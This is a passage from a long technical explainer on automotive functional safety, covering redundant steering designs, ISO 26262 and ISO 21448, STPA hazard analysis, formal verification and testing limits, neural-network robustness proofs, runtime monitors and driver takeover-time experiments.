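Becker and colleagues sketch a fail-safe design and a fail-operational one. The fail-safe car has two computers and a mechanical backup, similar to the clutch in Infiniti's Q50. If the computers' outputs differ, the backup engages, so the system doesn't need to identify the faulty computer. The fail-operational car has no such backup, so its system does need to identify the faulty computer. Three computers can do this by majority vote. Another design uses four computers in two pairs, and a pair drops out when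 its two outputs differ.

After one fault, the fail-operational car can still steer fully but has less redundancy, and it shows an amber warning. After a second fault, it restricts how the driver can use it. If the steering fails completely, the car gradually cuts driving power until it stops, and braking individual wheels may provide a little steering as it slows.

ISO's steer-by-wire standard defines the safe state as a speed of 10 km/h or less, with a warning. At that speed a car has a hundredth of the kinetic energy it has at 100 km/h. The standard notes that drivers who lose steering tend to turn the wheel further instead of braking at once. It therefore requires the car to brake itself to a standstill if steering is completely lost, provided the automatic braking still works, rather than relying on the driver to do so.

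Production systems follow the same principle. EDI Weekly's *The X-By-Wire Era Begins* reports that Nexteer's system has two controllers, two power supplies and several communication and actuation paths, with backups that engage within milliseconds. It attributes the system's ASIL D approval to DAkkS, Germany's accreditation body, but DAkkS accredits the organisations that certify products, so one of those probably issued the certificate.

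The same change happens in higher layers. Lane centring at Level 2 can switch itself off after a fault if the driver is attentive and ready to steer. At Levels 3 and 4, it must keep steering with whatever still works until a driver takes over or the car reaches a minimal risk condition.

### Hazards with nothing broken

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a failed circuit board that makes a camera lose the lane. A camera can also lose the lane because snow covers the markings, and the car may then leave the road even though every part is working. ISO 21448, published as a preliminary specification in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022, covers this second kind of hazard. It applies to systems from Level 1 to Level 5 that depend on complex sensors and algorithms to understand their surroundings.

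Engineers using ISO 21448 look for *triggering conditions*, such as low sun, worn road markings or an unusual junction, that could make a correctly built system behave dangerously. They rate the risk and then improve the system or restrict its operational design domain. They set an acceptance criterion in advance, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour, to decide when to stop. Engineers can address the triggering conditions they have thought of, but they need long testing to find the others, and they can't be sure they have found them all.

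The standard also covers people's misunderstandings of machines. If a driver expects the car to stop for a red light but the designers never intended it to, the hazard comes from that expectation. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) applies a draft of the method to a Level 3 motorway system, where such expectations matter because the driver may look away but must still respond.

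*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at MIT developed, starts from the control loop instead of the components. Electronic Design's *Why current safety analysis methods fail at covering lethal system designs* sets out its four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent, such as a crash.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what sends commands and what feedback comes back.
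3. Find the commands that would be unsafe, and the circumstances in which they would be.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about, including through missing or misleading feedback.

The table shows the third step, and the beginning of the fourth, for the command "steer left" in a car with lane keeping that is moving towards the right edge of its lane.

| How the command can be unsafe | What happens | How this can happen with every part working |
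|---|---|---|
| It doesn't come | The car leaves the lane | Low sun hides the marking from the camera |
| It comes when it shouldn't | The car steers back towards an obstacle that the driver is avoiding | The system follows lane markings and doesn't recognise the obstacle |
| It comes too late | The wheels are off the road before the car turns | The paint is worn, and the camera recognises it late |
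| It stops too soon | The car drifts again in the middle of a bend | The marking ends at a junction |
| It lasts too long | The car crosses to the other side of the lane | The estimate of the car's position lags behind its movement |

Each row leads to a requirement. The second row, for example, requires lane keeping to give way to deliberate steering, so the system needs a sensor that can tell a deliberate turn from a drift. The fourth requires a signal that the driver can feel or hear when the help ends, because a driver who has stopped looking at the road may miss a symbol on the dashboard.

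NHTSA's lane-centring study found 48 unsafe commands, 21 of them from the driver. One of the system's unsafe commands was to switch off when the driver isn't paying attention. Designers include this function to discourage misuse, but it can leave a moving car with nobody steering. A search for broken parts would be unlikely to find this problem, because the function is working as designed.

The evidence that STPA finds more than older methods is mixed. The steer-by-wire study also used a *hazard and operability study*, a method from the process industry in which analysts consider what would happen if each function did too much, too little, the opposite or nothing. The two methods produced nearly the same list of hazards. STPA added only the case in which neither driver nor car is steering, and the analysts decided that an existing hazard already covered it. STPA contributed more when the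 analysts looked for causes. It produced 760 possible causes, 451 of which were outside disturbances or interactions with other parts of the vehicle. The analysts got these numbers by applying a list of prompts to every component and connection, so the length of the list doesn't prove that it is complete.

### The assumption about people

Controllability has the weakest basis of the three ratings. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes the 90% threshold for C2 and adds that analysts must still make many assumptions to reach a class. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018) points out that the standard gives examples of situations and the reactions that would avoid harm, but is less clear about how to build evidence for a rating.

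A direct test would need many people. If 29 drivers experience a failure and all of them avoid harm, engineers can say with 95% confidence that at least 90% of similar drivers would. Showing the 99% needed for C1 would take 299 drivers, all of whom avoid harm. The volunteers would also have to be as tired, distracted and unprepared as the car's future owners.

Companies usually rely on expert judgement instead. Helen Monkhouse, an automotive safety engineer, examined this practice in her University of York doctoral thesis, *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes* (2022). She considers it workable for conventional cars, whose controls have barely changed in a century. She describes a European project that simulated vehicle failures and found that the results agreed with experts' earlier desk-based ratings.

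Engineers can also turn a judgement about drivers into a limit that software enforces. In one of Monkhouse's examples, a car's acceleration must not exceed what the driver requested by more than 1.5 m/s² for longer than one second. In that second, the car gains about 5 km/h and travels 0.75 metres further than it should, which a driver can correct by lifting off the accelerator and braking. For cars with a motor in each wheel, engineers limited the difference in power between two motors to 30 kilowatts per tonne, based on experiments on drivers' responses.

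According to Monkhouse, these judgements rest on three assumptions that engineers rarely state:

- The driver is always in control of the car and responsible for it, as the Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic, presumed.
- The driver is part of the control loop at all times, and so knows what the car and the traffic are doing.
- A faulty system can safely shut itself down.

Lane keeping puts all three in doubt. The system acts when a car drifts out of its lane, often because the driver has stopped paying attention. An inattentive driver is the least likely to notice a failure, yet has to cope with it. Shutting down may be the wrong response, because the system stops helping just when the driver needs it.

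Monkhouse also asks how lane keeping affects the ratings engineers gave older systems. Analysts may have judged a sudden loss of power steering controllable because the driver has both hands on the wheel and is already steering. If a new layer encourages drivers to hold the wheel loosely, that judgement may no longer hold, even though the power steering itself has not changed. Adding a layer can therefore mean repeating the analysis of every system beneath it.

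Ratings can also go out of date as people change their behaviour. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf warn in *Considering human/machine interactions* that a designer's model of the driver may become wrong as drivers adapt to automation. They also cite an analysis of automated-vehicle crashes that suggests failures blamed on human error may start with wrong design assumptions about people. Boeing's wrong assumption about how 737 MAX pilots would respond showed that aircraft designers face the same risk.

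ISO's new steer-by-wire standard applies only to hands-on manual driving. It excludes automated steering and doesn't cover drivers who misuse a system by letting go of the wheel. Manufacturers who combine steer-by-wire with lane centring need a further analysis of the combination.

Monkhouse's remedy is a version of STPA for shared control. She objects that STPA diagrams usually put the human above the machine, giving it orders, although in a modern car the two divide the work at every level, from choosing a route to turning the wheel. In her method, analysts list the skills a journey requires, such as keeping to the lane or giving way, and assign each one to the driver or the system. They then examine how the driver and the system each perceive and understand the situation, decide and act, and look for where they could differ. For example, a driver may believe that the car has detected a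 merging lorry when the driver is responsible for handling merging traffic.

Monkhouse applied the method herself to driver assistance, partial automation and a Level 3 system, and worked with engineers from the company Oxbotica to apply it to a highly automated vehicle. She presents the result as a proof of concept. The method makes assumptions about the driver explicit so that others can challenge them, but testing those assumptions still requires evidence from real drivers.

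### Rating a driverless vehicle's own fallback

The problem is more obvious in a car with no driver. NHTSA's analysts found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on rating controllability for automated vehicles, and gave every hazard at Levels 4 and 5 the worst rating, C3. This is cautious, but a vehicle with an excellent backup gets the same rating as one with none.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes rating the vehicle's own ability to cope. Three of the paper's six authors work for Torc Robotics, a driverless-lorry company owned by Daimler Truck. The paper was published in June 2026, and no standards body has adopted its proposal, though ISO lists the relevant part of ISO 26262 as due for revision.

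The main measure is *transferability*, the vehicle's ability to hand control from its main driving system to a fallback and reach a minimal risk condition before the fault causes harm. It has four classes. At T0 the fallback takes over seamlessly, at T1 it works reliably but with some limitations, at T2 it works only in some conditions, and at T3 there is no usable fallback. Engineers would test the classes by deliberately causing faults and recording how quickly the fallback starts, how often it succeeds and where the vehicle stops.

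The most useful part of the proposal compares the class that the design promises with the class that tests support in a particular place. Suppose a lorry's designers claim T1 because the lorry can pull on to the hard shoulder. In roadworks with no shoulder, it can only stop in its lane, which might put it in T2. The gap is one class, so the company would have to qualify its claim, test further or keep the lorry off such roads.

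A second measure, *predictability*, rates from P0 to P3 how well other road users can anticipate the vehicle's behavior. The paper quotes ISO 26262 as defining controllability by the driver's reactions, but the NHTSA studies quote a definition that covers everyone involved, including people outside the vehicle. Under that wider definition, a pedestrian who steps back from a driverless car already contributes to controllability, and can do so because the car's behavior is predictable.

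Shinde and colleagues combine the two measures by adding one to the T number for P2 or two for P3, up to a maximum of three. A vehicle rated T1 and P2 would score 2, equivalent to C2. They call the formula illustrative and say that nobody has yet calibrated it against real hazardous events.

The paper is unclear about how the score should affect the ASIL. It states that a good score must not relax the ASIL, but it also describes entering the score in the ISO 26262 lookup table, where a hazard with S3, E4 and C2 comes out as ASIL C instead of D. If the score did lower the class, companies could use the fallback to justify weaker requirements for the fallback itself. To prevent this, the paper forbids companies to count a fallback both as a reason for a lower class and as the safety measure that satisfies it.

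The proposal has the advantage of replacing an assumption about drivers with a fallback that engineers can test on demand. But the arithmetic for drivers also applies to fallbacks. Completing 299 trials without a failure supports a success rate of only 99%, and only for the faults and roads tested.

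## Formal proof and testing of the software

Testing shows what a system did in the cases that engineers tried, whereas a *formal proof* covers every case that a mathematical description allows. Engineers write a *specification* of what the software must do and describe the software, or its design, in a form that a computer can analyse. A program then either proves that the description meets the specification in every possible run or produces a *counterexample*, a run in which it doesn't.

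The result holds only if the description matches the real system and the specification includes everything that matters, and the proof can't check either condition. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (2026), a paper on medical software, gives the example of the flight-control software in the Airbus A340 and A380. Analysts checked every possible execution and showed that the program had no arithmetic or memory faults. The division by zero behind the Honda recall was an arithmetic fault, so the same kind of analysis might have caught it. But a program without such faults can still move a control surface to the wrong angle.

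### Model checking a car's backup logic

*Model checking* is a proof method for systems with a finite number of states. A program explores the states that a model can reach and checks whether the required properties hold on every path. *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner, 2020) describes the use of this method on a BMW system for highly automated driving.

The system has a main channel and a backup channel because it must be fail-operational. The *arbitration logic*, software spread across several computers, selects which parts of each channel drive the car. It can select the normal mode or one of three fallback modes. If it selects a failed channel, the redundancy is useless.

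The researchers modelled each computer as a small machine with states such as "ready", "active" and "passive". Each step of the model represented 10 milliseconds. If a message didn't arrive, the receiving computer relied on the last one for 30 milliseconds before treating the sender as failed. The researchers then added 42 failure states, covering computers, communication and power supplies, and wrote 38 properties in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. In plain words, the requirements included these:

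- Automated driving starts only after every computer has reported that it is ready.
- After a failure, the right fallback mode becomes active within a set time.
- Two modes are never active together.
- After switching to a fallback mode, the system doesn't return to normal mode.

The check covered every single failure and every ordered pair, a total of 42 + 42 × 42 = 1,806 combinations. A complete search used too much time and memory, so the check used *bounded* model checking, which covers only a fixed number of steps. With a limit of 70 steps, it took about 30 hours on a machine with 40 processor cores. Seventy steps represent 0.7 seconds of operation, which is long enough to start the system, introduce two failures and observe the switchover, but too short to find a fault that takes ten minutes to develop.

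The companion paper, Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues (2021), *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System*, reports that the project found one case in which the design violated its specification, although the design was mature and already in road tests. If a communication bus recovered from a failure at a particular moment, two operating modes became active at once. Schmid and colleagues call the violation theoretical, but a road test would probably miss it because it depends on exact timing.

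They also checked the properties themselves by reversing the required outcome for selected failures and confirming that the program then reported a violation. Without this step, a badly written property could pass because its condition never arises.

All the computers in the model updated at the same instant, whereas real ones take turns and wait for messages. The one fault the researchers found depended on timing, so this simplification may hide others in the real system. The model also left out combinations of three or more failures. The researchers treated a corrupted message as a missing one, assuming that error detection would catch it, and relied on other analyses to rule out common-cause failures. Above all, they built the model from the specifications, so the proof covered the design and not the code in the car. The proof also did not cover how well the car would steer in the mode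 that the logic selected.

### Proving the code itself

Engineers can also prove properties of the program that a vehicle runs. Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues (2026), in *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code*, did this for two modules from Scania lorries. One warns the driver when the power-steering fluid runs low, and the other blocks the gearbox valves when a gear change could make the engine overspeed.

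Each function has a *contract*, which states what must be true before the function runs and what it guarantees afterwards. A tool turned the code and contracts into small logical statements, and automatic solvers proved all 80 for the fluid module and all 86 for the gearbox module, in under 15 seconds each. Preparing the contracts and getting the proofs to work took about two person-weeks per module. The fluid module has 88 lines of code and 271 lines of contracts.

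Interpreting the requirements was harder than solving. The written requirements for the fluid module were so poor that the researchers had to consult the existing code to understand some of them. This weakens the proof a little, because a mistake in the code could have been carried into the contract. The proof also assumes that the other modules, such as the database that supplies the sensor readings, meet their own contracts.

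The same tools can check code written by a language model, since the check doesn't depend on trusting the programmer. In the reported runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o wrote gearbox modules that passed the proof. Their fluid modules did not pass within ten minutes, which doesn't show that the code was wrong. Stronger models were available by late 2026, so these results are a poor guide to what AI can now write.

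### Testing with the real electronics

In *fault injection*, engineers deliberately cut a power supply, block or corrupt messages, or change values in a computer's memory, then check whether the system responds correctly and in time. This tests the actual backup and can reveal faults that the design documents don't show. However, engineers can inject only the faults they have thought of, and timing multiplies the number of tests. Schmid and colleagues' version of the BMW model had 48 failures, which make 2,256 ordered pairs. If each failure could begin at any of 50 moments, there would be 5.6 million tests, which would take nearly two years at ten seconds each. Model checking can cover such combinations in days, and engineers can then use fault injection to test the model's predictions on real equipment.

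*Hardware-in-the-loop* testing connects the real electronic control unit to a simulated car. The simulator calculates the car's movement and sends the unit the signals that the car's sensors would produce. The unit responds as it would on the road, and the simulator uses its commands to calculate the next movement. Engineers can test the real code, processor and message timing in a skid or a crash without endangering anyone. The results depend on how well the simulator represents tyres, sensors and other road users. The test has to run in real time because the unit works at its normal speed, so engineers need more test benches to collect more hours of testing in the same period.

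Even a large set of tests can leave parts of a program untested. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads the source code of a driving system's planner and creates traffic scenarios to exercise it. On Apollo, Baidu's Level 4 system, the tests reached 84% of the planner's functions but only 63% of its decision outcomes, though the tool did better than the alternatives it was compared with. Some of the remaining outcomes may be impossible to reach in any real situation, but testing alone can't show which.

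### How much can failure-free operation show?

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 / n ≈ 3 / n

After n hours without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

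| Operation without a failure | Hours | 95% upper bound on failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz's million test kilometres, at 50 km/h | 20,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 test benches running all year | 876,000 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| A million cars for one year, 300 hours each | 300 million | 10⁻⁸ |
| A million cars for ten years | 3 billion | 10⁻⁹ |

The ASIL D target for random hardware failures is 10⁻⁸ per hour, and the usual aviation target for catastrophic failures is 10⁻⁹ per hour. A manufacturer can't show that a system meets either target by testing it before sale. Testing a single machine for long enough to show 10⁻⁹ would take more than 340,000 years.

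Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected the idea of getting around the problem by having separate teams write several versions of the program and multiplying the versions' failure rates. This works only if the versions fail independently, and showing independence at such low failure rates would take just as much testing.

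Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), concluded that other evidence, such as a good development process or experience with similar products, helps fill the gap, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. They also showed that if engineers start with no information about the failure rate, n hours without a failure by themselves give only about an even chance of running another n hours without one.

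Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles (2.996 divided by that rate) without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

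Showing that a system improves safety takes even more test driving. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) cites an estimate of 6.62 billion test kilometres for motorways with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres. That is ten times the average distance between fatal accidents, which would allow a safer system to have a few fatal accidents during the test.

All these calculations assume that the test resembles later use and that the system stays the same. A company that changes the software partway through can count the earlier miles only if it shows that the change did not make the system less safe. Less serious crashes are more common, so engineers can measure their rate much sooner, but they then have to argue that the rate of minor crashes predicts the rate of deaths.

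### Why a perception network is hard to prove correct

Proving that software is correct requires a specification of what it must do. For a braking controller, engineers can specify that the car must brake if an obstacle is closer than the stopping distance. But a neural network that perceives the road receives an image as a long list of brightness values, and nobody can write a rule that identifies all the lists that show a pedestrian and no others. Developers train networks on examples because they lack such a rule, and without one they cannot prove that the network recognises pedestrians.

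Researchers usually prove a weaker property, *local robustness*. They take one image that the network classifies correctly and allow every pixel to change by up to a small amount, ε. The network passes if its answer stays the same for every image within those limits. To prove this, a verifier calculates bounds on the values in each layer, ending with the final scores. If these bounds guarantee that the correct class always scores highest, the property holds. If they are too wide to decide, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases.

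Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers created it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

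The best tools settled all 186 problems about ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. These networks have five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation, so engineers can state the requirements in physical terms. Image networks are harder to verify, and the table shows three that their developers trained to make verification easy. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are standard collections of small photographs, and pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255.

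| Images | Largest change to each pixel | Correct on unaltered images | Proved correct for every allowed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 84% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57% | 35% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41% | 28% |

Networks trained to tolerate larger changes were much less accurate on ordinary photographs. The CIFAR-10 network trained for changes of up to 8 steps, about 3% of the brightness scale, got 43% of them wrong. That error rate is too high for use in a car, even if many of the network's answers come with a proof.

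The competition's road problems were also much simpler than driving. One used a cut-down object detector with images of 52 by 52 pixels. Another used traffic-sign networks, the best of which recognised 96% of German signs but only 82% of Chinese ones. A robustness proof for a German sign covers only slightly altered versions of that sign, so it can't detect this weakness.

Verifiers are also software, and they can produce wrong results. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require a proof that a separate program can check.

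Ghalan and colleagues tried to replace arbitrary pixel changes with something closer to bad weather. In a simulator, they trained small networks to steer a car from a camera image at 20 miles per hour. They took a clear image and a foggy one from the same position and blended them:

image(s) = clear + s × (foggy − clear), with s from 0 to 1

The verifier then had one unknown, the strength s, instead of thousands of pixels. It calculated how far the steering could drift at any strength. The car had 67 centimetres to spare on each side. A steady steering error of 0.84 degrees would use that up in 1.85 seconds, so 0.84 degrees became the limit for the average error along the route. The researchers repeated the analysis for night and low sun.

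On the simulated motorway, the verifier's results matched the test drives in every case. On the city road, the verifier did not certify one network for fog or for night, although the car stayed in its lane in both conditions during the test drives. The verifier allowed the fog's strength to vary from one point to the next, which the test drives did not.

Another network on the city road left its lane on every lap in full fog, although its calculated error there was only 0.69 of the limit. The calculated error exceeded the limit only for a blend with 41% fog, where it reached 1.01 of the limit. Ghalan and colleagues take this as evidence that proof can find failures between test conditions. But the result also shows a weakness in their measure, because the car failed in full fog, where the calculated error was acceptable. They have not yet driven the cars at the intermediate strengths, and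 a blend of two images is only a stand-in for real fog.

### A simple monitor above a complex controller

If engineers can't prove that a complex controller is safe, they can place a simpler program above it and prove properties of that program instead. Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed this idea in the 1990s as the *Simplex architecture*. It has three parts: a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that switches between them. The complex controller may do anything as long as the simple one could still bring the machine to safety, and the monitor must switch to the simple controller before it loses that ability.

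*Mosaic* (2026), a framework that combines several motion planners for automated driving, uses a similar check. Before the car follows a planner's proposal, a verifier predicts whether it would cause a collision within two seconds. If so, the system rejects the proposal and tries the next one. The planners' original checks worked only below 5 metres per second and responded by braking at 4.05 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at 5 metres per second needs about 3 metres to stop, well within the 10 metres it would travel in two seconds. At 20 metres per second, it needs 49 metres to stop but would travel only 40 in two seconds, so a two-second warning about a stationary obstacle would come too late if braking were the only fallback. The developers kept the check simple for a benchmark and applied it at all speeds, but a production monitor would have to look further ahead as the car goes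 faster.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) argues that a monitor of this kind can serve as an independent safety mechanism under ISO 26262, because engineers can verify its rules even when they can't verify the network. The monitor can also record each violation, which helps developers improve the network. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies both proof and monitoring to an open-source driving system. The monitor detects when the real car departs from the model that the proof assumed.

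The monitor is another layer, and it can also cause harm. Suppose a controller issues a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours, every such command would cause a crash if not stopped, and the monitor catches 99% of them. That leaves one crash per million hours. Suppose the monitor also brakes needlessly once in 1,000 hours, and 1% of these stops lead to a rear-end collision. That adds one crash per 100,000 hours. The car is still about nine times safer than it was without the monitor, but false alarms now cause ten of every eleven crashes. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce false alarms but let more dangerous commands through.

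A monitor also needs the positions of obstacles. If it gets them from the same network as the controller, neither will respond to a pedestrian whom the network misses. A proof of the monitor's logic would still be valid, but it would assume a correct list of obstacles. Separate sensors, such as a radar that measures distance directly, make this common-cause failure less likely, though they produce false alarms of their own. With partial automation, the driver also has to understand why the car suddenly brakes when only the monitor has detected the reason.

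### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

In December 2024, ISO published *ISO/PAS 8800*, its specification for the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, which supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies the specification to a model that estimates a battery's charge. It explains that engineers first decide which parts of the system ISO 26262 still covers, then assign safety requirements to the AI system and follow a separate development cycle for it.

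According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), engineers should derive those requirements from the system's functions, its assigned safety requirements, a definition of the inputs it may receive, and weaknesses that appear in operation. For a pedestrian detector, the definition of inputs would cover the range of lighting, weather and distances. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) lists the standard's recommended remedies for weaknesses in neural networks, including redundancy, robustness testing and *data augmentation* (adding altered examples to the training data).

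This approach moves much of the safety work from the code to the data and the tools that produce the network, but engineers must still choose target error rates. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers have already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for each AI component, which it says they have not done for Level 3 systems. To do so for a pedestrian detector, they would need to know how often a missed detection leads to a crash, which depends on how long the miss lasts, whether another sensor detects the person and how fast the car is going.

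*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the methods in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for language models in vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims people intend. A carmaker that buys a model from another company may also depend on that company for evidence about how the model was trained. In a moving car, a correct answer can also arrive too late.

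## Experiments with drivers and pilots

Proofs and bench tests check the machine. Researchers test whether a person can work through an automation layer, or take over from it in time, by putting drivers, pilots and plant operators in simulators or on closed tracks. They then make the automation fail or reach its limits.

### How long a takeover takes

*Takeover time* is the time between a request to resume driving and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking input. Researchers usually count an input once the steering wheel has turned more than two degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10%. The *time budget* is the time available to the driver, from the request until the system stops driving or the car reaches a hazard.

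Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on the subject. They cite an earlier analysis of 520 cases from the literature, in which the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds and the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 110 km/h, a car covers 83 metres in 2.72 seconds and about 600 metres in 19.79.

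The review lists 23 factors that affect takeover time. Drivers generally respond faster when the situation is urgent and more slowly when they are absorbed in another task. One study found that older drivers were slower, but another found no significant difference by age. Among 1,143 takeovers reported from four manufacturers, the average takeover time was only 1.14 seconds.

The 2.72 seconds is an average of study averages, so it doesn't show how long the slow drivers in each study took. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times are typically right-skewed, with a long tail of slow responses. Nobody can respond in much less than half a second, but someone absorbed in a film may need several times as long as most people.

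The table shows why this matters by comparing an illustrative skewed curve (log-normal, with a median of 2.4 seconds and a mean of 2.72 seconds) with a symmetrical bell curve that has the same mean and standard deviation.

| Time budget | Distance at 110 km/h | Drivers who have not yet acted, skewed curve | Drivers who have not yet acted, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.72 s | 83 m | 40% | 50% |
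| 5 s | 153 m | 7% | 6% |
| 7 s | 214 m | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 10 s | 306 m | 0.2% | Under 0.0001% |

A designer who assumed the bell curve would expect a seven-second budget to be too short for about one driver in 600, but on the skewed curve it is too short for about one in 60. Both curves have the same mean, so the designer can't tell from the mean which rate to expect.

### How much time to allow

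Experiments with distracted drivers commonly give them seven seconds to take over from the automation. Liang and colleagues cite one study in which drivers given seven seconds still had a poor grasp of the traffic around them, and another suggesting that seven may not be enough for most drivers in real conditions. Researchers' recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds.

Some of this disagreement comes from different aims. One study asked older drivers about their experience, and they preferred a takeover time of 45 seconds to one of 15. Another team wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe, and considered 10 seconds acceptable. Vehicle speed also matters, and one study found seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

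Drivers who are given more time to take over generally take longer but do it better. When time is short, they respond quickly but tend to overreact. A short takeover time is therefore a poor measure of success, because the driver may have been startled and wrenched the wheel.

Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict how long its driver needs at that moment and add a buffer:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

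Subtracting typical takeover times from the time budgets that studies recommend leaves an average buffer of 6.0 seconds. Adding the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds gives a total of 8.65 seconds, in which a car at 110 km/h travels 264 metres. A car can easily give that much notice if its map shows that its operational design domain ends at the next exit. To give the same notice of a lorry stopped in the lane, the car's sensors would have to recognise the problem from 264 metres away.

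Very long budgets also have drawbacks, since a driver who sees nothing wrong may mistake an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues expect results to improve as the budget grows and then decline slowly, but nobody has measured this curve. Their proposal also depends on predicting an individual driver's response in real time, but the drivers who most need a longer budget are those whose response is unusual.

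Drivers also take time to drive steadily after their first input. Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, analysed 704 takeovers from two simulator experiments, with 30 and 28 drivers. The drivers played a number puzzle on a phone while the car drove through a town, and normally had five seconds' notice. Their steering settled about 8 seconds after they took over, and their speed after 8 to 10. Their skin conductance, a sign of arousal, had still not settled when the measurements ended a few seconds later.

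These figures may overstate the time drivers need to recover. The car handed back control at pedestrian crossings, at a junction where the driver had to change lanes, near a school and for parking. Changing lanes and parking require a lot of steering even from someone who has been driving by hand, and the experiments had no comparison group that drove by hand throughout.

However, other research that Gruden and colleagues cite suggests longer recoveries. In three experiments, drivers said "stable" when they felt in full control, which took between 11.5 and 28.7 seconds on average. In another study, about a quarter of drivers spent more than 10 seconds of each minute outside their lane, for more than five minutes after the takeover.

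### Late warnings on a test track

A time budget is useful only if the car detects that it needs help. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of two partially automated cars from different manufacturers on a closed site in Chengdu. Each car entered right-hand bends with a radius of 250 or 500 metres, at speeds from 60 to 120 km/h. One car left its lane in three of the six tests, and the other in one.

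The cars warned their drivers between 0.42 and 0.79 seconds before leaving the lane. The first car's warnings came 0.56 seconds ahead on average, or 17 metres at 110 km/h. A driver who took the typical 2.72 seconds to begin steering would do so more than two seconds and 66 metres after the car left its lane. Both cars also switched off their lane keeping as soon as they gave the warning.

In obstacle tests at 60 km/h, neither car recognised an overturned car, a traffic cone or a cardboard box. Both recognised a pedestrian standing beside the road and gave a warning, but neither slowed down.

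Neither car issued a takeover request in any test, so Li and colleagues counted warnings as requests. This standard is strict for partial automation, because the driver should be watching the road anyway, but it is a fair test of what happens to a driver who has come to rely on the warnings.

The study is better evidence about the two cars than about people. Its two drivers were young and experienced, knew the test procedure in advance and repeated each scenario three times. They never took over in the bends, because the track was wide enough to let the car drift.

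Li and colleagues nevertheless give minimum times for a safe takeover, 4.12 seconds for speed control and 1.87 seconds for steering. Neither figure measures how long drivers need. The researchers got the 4.12 seconds by adding the 2.72 seconds from the literature to 1.40 seconds, the average time left before impact when their drivers stepped in for obstacles the car had missed. Under the test rules, drivers had to step in once the car was two seconds or less from a collision, so the 1.40 seconds largely reflects the rules.

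The figure of 1.87 seconds is the sum of the same 1.40 seconds and the 0.47 seconds of warning that the second car gave before it left its lane. Calculated this way, the time a driver needs would be shorter if the car warned even later, so designers shouldn't use either figure as a time budget.

### Seeing the obstacle and not acting

The usual precaution with partial automation is to make sure that the driver watches the road and holds the wheel. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo Cars found that this may not be enough. In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable system for 30 minutes. The car ahead then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the driver had to avoid.

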